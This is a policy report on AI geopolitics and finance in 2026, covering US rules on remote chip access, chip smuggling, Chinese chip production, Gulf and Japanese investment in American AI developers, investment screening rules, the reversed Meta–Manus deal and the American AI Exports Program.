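A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the rule against renting chips this way appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a controversy that included suspected chip diversion, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later.

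Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips concerned. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes count in the same way.

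The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A provider therefore cannot stay below the limit by splitting one large cluster among several buildings. A developer might still rent smaller clusters from unconnected providers for experiments or for serving customers, but using them together for one training run would require linking them, and their TPP would then be counted together.

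"Knowledge" of a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable, and a supplier has to ask the data centre how it checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The duty also continues after delivery. A data centre needs permission before it starts renting out chips it installed earlier to Chinese customers above the threshold, according to another summary in National Law Review (2026).

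Providers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would release them from. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate new content. This exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

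The rule covers exports, so it does not apply to chips in data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent more computing power there than in Malaysia without triggering the rule, though American authorities would find it much easier to see who was using the machines.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 chips stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it. Newer chips do more operations per second and reach the limit much sooner. National Law Review worked out approximate numbers:

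| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's current racks, with 72 B300s each, exceed a provider's allowance. The B300's advantage over the B200 comes mainly from 4-bit arithmetic, which helps inference more than training. A provider that buys B300s instead of B200s therefore uses up its allowance faster without a matching gain in training capacity.

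DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the new threshold. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take the 758 H800s that fit under the threshold about five months. At the same speed per chip, a frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than 12 years. A Chinese company can still test ideas, adapt models and serve some users below the threshold, but it cannot train a flagship model of that size.

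### Five countries and a disputed reading of the law

The rule also requires a licence to send the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Other provisions make it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its national caps and control on model weights.

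BIS may not have the power to do all of this. Its earlier advice put rentals outside the rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale also sees a sign of disagreement inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

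BIS now argues that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. That year's rule barred the export of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS reads this as covering a data centre that sells more than half its computing power to one such company, and it wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Even if a court eventually agrees with the firm, the legal risk may persuade cautious providers to drop Chinese customers before February.

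### Malaysia's position and China's reply

Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbours, according to the bank CIMB. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that in CIMB's worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed, economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. That would be a small loss for an economy that had just grown by 5.5 per cent in a year.

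On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). This distinction concerns factories more than rented computing power, so it leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

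Malaysia also lacks the information to enforce the American rule itself. Its trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Many operators provide only the building and electricity and may not know who uses the machines inside. The government expects to present a data-centre bill in 2027, but the 90 days may well run out before the bill becomes law. The US government has threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

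China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington on 17 November of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's warning that China "will take countermeasures" if Washington persists, but the ministry did not specify any.

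Minerals are China's obvious source of leverage. In 2023 it introduced export licences for gallium and germanium, which chip makers need, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States the day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths that would have covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. A month later the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the rare earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule, in force since late September, that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China therefore obtained a concession before carrying out its threat, which supports the Singapore analyst Hu Xinyue's view that such limits are most useful for bargaining.

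### Bills in Congress

A president can quickly loosen export rules, so several members of Congress want to write the controls into law. The Business Times commentary *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the main proposals. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced processors. The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing chip-making machines in China. An earlier proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill in 2025.

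In November, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat both demanded stricter enforcement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. BIS would have to enforce any new law, and both parties say the bureau has too few experts.

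### Smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the network behind them had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That is probably several thousand chips. Earlier that year the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed directly.

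The most prominent current case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and Malaysia's trade minister said his government had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). But at a closed hearing two days earlier, he had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. Huang had previously denied that this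 had happened, according to WXXI News.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed to be sold to China. If the method is sound, it identifies the type of chip but not its location. A model trained on chips rented in Malaysia would presumably show the same pattern as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai.

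Renting was less risky than smuggling and could reach a much larger scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a lot of it directly to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If the new rule blocks renting, smuggled chips become more valuable, so smuggling could increase.

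### Chinese chips

Chinese chips already handle much of the country's inference, and their share of the domestic market has risen to about two fifths. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in China told Global Times that Huawei and Cambricon chips can do many of the inference tasks companies wanted Nvidia's H200 for. Training is harder. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems.

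TPP is a rough measure of chip quality. By Huawei's published figures, its Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, four fifths of an H200's and less than a quarter of a B300's. The Ascend 950, which Huawei announced for 2026, has a TPP of only about 8,000. Huawei compensates by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which uses more electricity.

Huawei's chip output is harder to establish. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its best-known AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. Those would have a combined TPP of 7.5 billion, compared with 9.5 billion for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. By keeping the H200s out, Beijing was forgoing more computing power than a year's planned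 production of 910Cs would provide.

Past output also overstates what Chinese factories can do alone. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than two million processor dies made by TSMC. Each 910C contains two of these dies. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, increased its total capacity by about 10 per cent in the year to September 2026, but most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip. Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, remain a bottleneck.

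### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its technical report on V3.2, published in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because its training used less compute. This is better evidence than most complaints, because a developer gains little from advertising a weakness in its own product. Justin Lin, then a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research.

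Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. But in November 2026 he said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". Both statements may be true, since a stock of chips lasts for a while and demand for inference has grown enormously. Executives also have reasons to reassure investors and to object to new regulations.

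Rental prices suggest that the early controls did not hurt everyone in China. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* found that small Chinese providers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100 chips. The same server cost about $10 an hour in the United States. A severe shortage would have pushed the Chinese price above the American one. But the A100 was already an old chip, and the price of renting eight of them doesn't show how hard it was for a large developer to get 10,000 of the newest chips.

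### Slower models or faster substitutes?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but that this will take many years and selling chips in the meantime gives Chinese developers "a big boost". Jensen Huang, who wants to keep China dependent on American chips, argues that a complete ban gives Huawei a protected market. Chinese customers would pay for Huawei's next generation of chips and write their software for those chips, and American companies would lose the revenue. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions.

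Much of what Amodei and Huang claim is compatible. Controls could slow Chinese models for a few years and also end China's need for Nvidia sooner. Their disagreement is over how much China's investment in chips depends on whether American ones are available.

The evidence on the Chinese government favours Amodei. Beijing set up its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and it restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington offered them. It is therefore not about to become dependent on American chips. Huang has the better case on private companies, which bought Nvidia's chips for as long as they could. Huawei would have found it much harder to win their orders against unrestricted competition. American controls and Beijing's restrictions both push those companies towards domestic chips, and nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

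The argument about lost revenue looks weak for now. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that China does not get goes to another customer, often an American developer.

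Controls on chip-making machines matter more to the dispute than either side usually admits. A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, but Chinese factories can make fewer of those substitutes if the machines are banned too. Huang's warning therefore matters most if China obtains advanced machines or learns to build them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the controls on these machines were crucial to America's lead.

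How long a loss of chips delays a rival depends on how fast its remaining supply grows:

Delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ share of compute kept) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The Institute for Progress estimates that more than two fifths of China's compute is rented or smuggled. If China lost all of that and the remaining 60 per cent or so grew four- to fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI found frontier training runs to be growing, China would return to its old level in about four months. If the remainder only doubled each year, recovery would take nearly nine months. Leading American developers would keep adding chips in the meantime. The growth rate therefore matters more than the initial loss, and it depends largely on how many chips Huawei and its suppliers can make.

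The February deadline may be a better test than any earlier policy change. If compute is the main constraint, developers that rented heavily abroad, such as Moonshot AI, should fall further behind than those with large supplies at home. If developers can switch quickly to Chinese chips, flagship models trained entirely on those chips should appear in 2027 without a longer lag. However, American companies' measures against distillation began to take effect at about the same time and could cause similar delays. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how much rented compute each developer lost and which chips it used instead, but Chinese companies seldom publish either.

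## How does foreign money shape frontier developers?

American developers can buy the chips that Washington withholds from China, but they have to commit to payments years before they earn the revenue to cover them. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power. Its revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Few investors can back a company on that scale, and several of those who can are foreign, including the Japanese technology group SoftBank and state-backed investors in Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

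### Why developers raise more than they spend

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had raised far more than it needed for current bills. The reserves probably served mainly to show that it could keep its promises, because a company that builds a data centre for one tenant wants evidence that the tenant can keep paying for years.

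Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's rival developer, under contracts that run into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the SpaceXAI contracts at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic's June reserves would have paid for those contracts alone for three and a half years. Investors' money therefore affects how many chips a developer can order for future models long before the developer spends it.

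### Who has invested, and how much

Abu Dhabi launched the investment firm MGX in 2024, with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs MGX. In 2026 the firm closed a $49 billion fund, $4 billion above its target. NDTV reports that investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America contributed, so not all of the money is Emirati.

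News reports usually give the size of a whole funding round, which may be many times what one participant paid.

| Investor | Developer | Round | Investor's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | xAI | January 2026, $20bn | Undisclosed |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026, $30bn; May 2026, $65bn | Undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026, $122bn | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025, $13bn; May 2026, $65bn | Undisclosed |
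| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | January 2026, $20bn | $3bn |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | March 2026, $122bn | $30bn |

The four funding rounds that MGX joined total $237 billion. Its entire fund would have covered about a fifth of that, and it has spread the fund over 14 companies. It plans to invest about $10 billion a year, so its share of these rounds was probably a few per cent.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November. At that price, $20 billion buys about 206 million shares, or 1.6 per cent of Anthropic. MGX must own somewhat more, because the gain excludes what it paid for its shares. By comparison, Amazon owns 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent.

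Qatar's fund confirmed that it had joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round but not how much it had invested (Maceda, *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*). A person familiar with the deal said the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and regarded language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks (Semafor, *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). Qatar has also invested in xAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has an indirect stake through Humain, whose xAI shares became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged in early 2026.

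SoftBank, a Japanese company, has a much larger stake in OpenAI than any Gulf investor is known to have. It put about $30 billion of its own money into the funding round it led in 2025, and in February 2026 it promised another $30 billion, a quarter of the round that closed in March. SoftBank said this would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion, for about 13 per cent of OpenAI. To help pay for it, SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares and borrowed heavily, so OpenAI's financing depends partly on how much banks will lend to SoftBank.

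### What investors get in return

Foreign investors' shares in frontier developers may carry little power. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how Anthropic separates ownership from control. The public buys Class A shares, with one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Amazon, Google and other strategic partners hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board of the commercial company, so SoftBank's 13 per cent stake does not give it control either.

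Large private investors usually see a company's accounts. According to Varghese, MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, when neither company was publicly traded yet. There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has received model weights or training methods.

Some investors also want data centres at home. In November 2025 xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, three months before Humain disclosed its $3 billion investment in xAI. OpenAI is a partner in a campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The parties may have negotiated these deals together with the investments, but no published contract makes one a condition of the other. In France, MGX is planning a campus with the state bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral, which will get priority access to the computing power.

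Developers cannot promise chips to a Gulf state because the US government issues the export licences. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had approved some Nvidia sales to the Emirates after the Emiratis planned matching investments in the United States. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX intends to place up to 80 per cent of its portfolio in the United States. Shares in Anthropic or OpenAI may help the Emirates earn goodwill in Washington, but any large investment in the United States could do the same.

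Companies that invest in their own customers get some of their money back as orders. Taiwan's TSMC joined Nvidia, Google and others in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic will spend much of its capital on chips that TSMC makes. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* describes a growing debate over whether such circular financing inflates valuations. SoftBank instead buys from the developer it funds. In 2025 it promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products and set up a joint venture to sell them in Japan.

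### One investor in three rivals

MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and, through SpaceX, xAI. Economists worry that such common ownership weakens competition. If OpenAI cuts its prices to win a customer from Anthropic, an investor that owns only OpenAI may profit. MGX gains on one holding and loses on the other. Because the lower price reduces the two companies' combined profit, MGX would prefer that neither cut prices. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but other economists have disputed their method.

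Foreign money probably increases competition among these developers. MGX could reduce competition only if managers took account of its wishes, and a stake of a few per cent gives it few votes with which to influence them. A company that issues new shares can spend the proceeds on more chips, and an investor that funds all three rivals makes it less likely that one of them drops out for lack of money. Buying shares from earlier investors does not have these effects, because the company receives nothing from the sale. MGX bought OpenAI shares this way, according to The National. Google has a stronger reason than MGX to want less competition, since it owns 13.7 per cent of Anthropic and sells rival models itself.

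A shared investor could also pass secrets from one rival to another. In October 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked its investors not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. Sam Altman later said that investors who took more than a passive stake in a competitor would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. MGX invested in OpenAI's 2024 funding round and later in both Anthropic and xAI.

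### Anthropic's change of policy

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then reversed its position. Despite this refusal, a Gulf investor acquired Anthropic shares in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its stake. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, but a company belonging to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million worth of the shares, and the money went to FTX's creditors.

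Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's new willingness to take Middle Eastern investment in a message to employees that *Wired* published in July 2025. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. Other American developers were already making deals there, and Anthropic had failed to persuade the industry to hold back. He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

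Amodei was willing to sell shares to Gulf investors but still opposed building large data centres in the region. A government with a data centre on its territory could seize the machines or threaten to switch them off, whereas a shareholder without special rights has only a claim on profits. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and proposed to refuse any further demands.

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy, most obviously over his argument that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Anthropic has also campaigned for strict controls on chip exports. The objection is fair on moral grounds, because an investor profits equally with or without voting rights. The distinction between shares and data centres makes sense on national security grounds, but as Amodei himself pointed out, an investor that may contribute billions to the next funding round has influence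 without any formal rights, and the company may hesitate to offend it.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 reduced this dependence. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from the private sale. All but about $2 billion went to the company, and the founders received the rest for selling their own shares. In one day, Anthropic raised about as much as Amodei had estimated was available in the whole Middle East. It now has less reason to worry that any one fund will decline to invest next time, although MGX also bought more shares in the offering.

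The listing also ended much of Anthropic's power to choose its shareholders. A Saudi fund can now buy Class A shares on Nasdaq. For now, the founders' votes limit what such a buyer could do. But if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears and Class A shareholders would have much more influence.

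### American rules on money coming in

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American company. In 2018 Congress extended its powers to cover some smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review such a stake if the investor gets a seat or an observer on the board, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data.

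Some investors must notify the committee in advance. For example, an investor in which a foreign government holds 49 per cent or more must do so before buying at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive company. A fund that buys 2 per cent of a frontier developer, without a board seat or access to technical information, will usually fall outside these rules. The purely financial investment that Amodei wanted therefore also spares both sides a review.

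The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can be strict when it does act. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a small Californian chip designer. Since February 2025, however, the Trump administration has promised investors from allied countries faster reviews if they keep their distance from China.

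### American rules on money going to China

The US Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology since January 2025. It bans investment in AI systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in any system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP or certain other uses. Epoch AI's estimate puts Kimi K2.5 below the training-compute threshold for a ban, although the model scored close to GPT-5.

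In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the thresholds and ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the ban would cover companies that build products on someone else's model and makers of AI-enabled robots and self-driving vehicles. A company could still adapt a third-party model for internal, non-commercial use without falling under the ban. The Treasury argues that no single measure can now identify advanced models, and Kimi K2.5 is evidence for this. But the proposed rule would put makers of warehouse robots under the same ban as frontier developers.

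Comments on the proposal are due on 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Outbound Investment 2.0* (2026). Publicly traded shares would remain exempt. K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) therefore predicts that the ban will fall mainly on private investments and those with governance rights. An American fund could buy listed shares in Z.ai or MiniMax in Hong Kong but could not join a private funding round at Moonshot AI. The proposal would cut young companies off from American investors' advice and contacts more than it would deprive established companies of money.

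Enforcement has been light so far. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'*. The number may be low because investors avoided China, few deals met the criteria or some went unreported. In its first penalty case, the Treasury fined an investor $200,000 for failing to report an AI investment of about $92,000, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

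### Manus and the Chinese rules

China restricts foreign purchases of its AI companies, and in 2026 it applied this policy to Butterfly Effect, a start-up that had already left the country. In March 2025 the company, which then had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Soon afterwards the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices and re-registered in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid the American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

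Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the AI startup Manus for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began to examine the deal in January, and in March China barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the purchase. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Meta had by then completed the purchase and built some of Manus's technology into its own products. A person familiar with the agency's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the order was meant chiefly to deter similar deals and to gain leverage before a summit between Trump and Xi.

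Meta complied, although that source had thought a completed deal would be hard to reverse. On 11 August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told certain users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta bought the company on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). Meta's engineers still have the knowledge they gained in those months, even though Beijing reversed the purchase.

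Manus was by then legally Singaporean, but this gave it little protection. Beijing considered where the technology and its inventors came from, much as Washington considers where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered when it controls chip exports. Beijing also had power over the founders. Small (2026) reports in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* that the decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to escape both governments by "Singapore-washing", moving a Chinese start-up to Singapore before seeking American money.

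Since October, an interim Chinese rule has required foreign takeovers of listed AI technologies to be registered, which should let Beijing learn of these deals earlier. Chinese founders now have to expect American objections if they raise money in the United States and Chinese objections if they sell their companies there, which makes Chinese or Hong Kong investors more attractive.

### Do cheap followers scare investors away?

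If a Chinese company can match a leading model cheaply, investors may refuse to fund the next expensive one. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share prices after two releases that might have led investors to that conclusion, R1 and Kimi K3. For R1, he measured the change between the market closes of 24 and 27 January 2025, when investors had begun to notice the model. For K3, he used 15 to 17 July 2026, which includes the release. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares that July, so for those two companies he used futures contracts from cryptocurrency exchanges.

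| | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

Taboga thinks investors drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors saw that if good models were that cheap to build and run, the world might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running a full set of tests was only 29 per cent cheaper. Investors therefore saw Moonshot as another supplier charging roughly the existing price, and the companies most like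 it had the most to lose.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the models caused them. Both periods fell during earnings season, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The contrast between the two episodes is also weaker than it looks, because Z.ai and MiniMax did not list until January 2026 and nobody can know whether their shares would also have collapsed after R1.

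Neither shock stopped the leading developers from raising money for long. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round two months after Nvidia's fall in January 2025, and Anthropic held its record listing four months after Kimi K3. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of traffic going to the four largest American developers' closed models fell from 64 per cent in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026. Traffic to those models still grew almost fortyfold, but total traffic grew much faster.

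The evidence contradicts the prediction that investors abandon the leader when a cheap follower appears. The leaders might still have raised even more without the Chinese models, and a few days of share prices cannot show whether they would have. The damage seems to fall first on developers just behind the frontier, as one would expect with open weights. Alibaba's shares fell only 0.7 per cent after Kimi K3's release and Tencent's 1.3 per cent, perhaps because both companies have large businesses besides their models.

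Anthropic has no such second business, and Goldman Sachs does not expect it to have positive annual free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint. Until then, a Chinese model that matched Claude at a tenth of the price could make Anthropic's next share sale much harder. Economists will be able to measure such a shock better from Anthropic's daily share price than from futures on a cryptocurrency exchange.

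## What does a country gain by exporting AI products and infrastructure?

Frontier developers cannot rely on investors to cover their losses forever, and many of the customers whose spending could replace that funding are abroad. Governments also want those customers because they hope foreign buyers will adopt their technical standards, support their diplomacy and find it hard to switch suppliers. American companies mostly sell chips, cloud services and access to closed models. Chinese developers give away open-weight models and sell cheap access to hosted ones, and Chinese manufacturers are starting to offer their own chips.

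### The American package

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order, which CyberScoop quotes, is meant to get American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide.

Under the American AI Exports Program, companies form a consortium and offer a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers as hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Foreign companies may join unless they are in China or have Chinese owners. The Commerce Department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Applicants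 must also name a target market and the foreign competitors there.

The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November 2026 it selected 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The sellers get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

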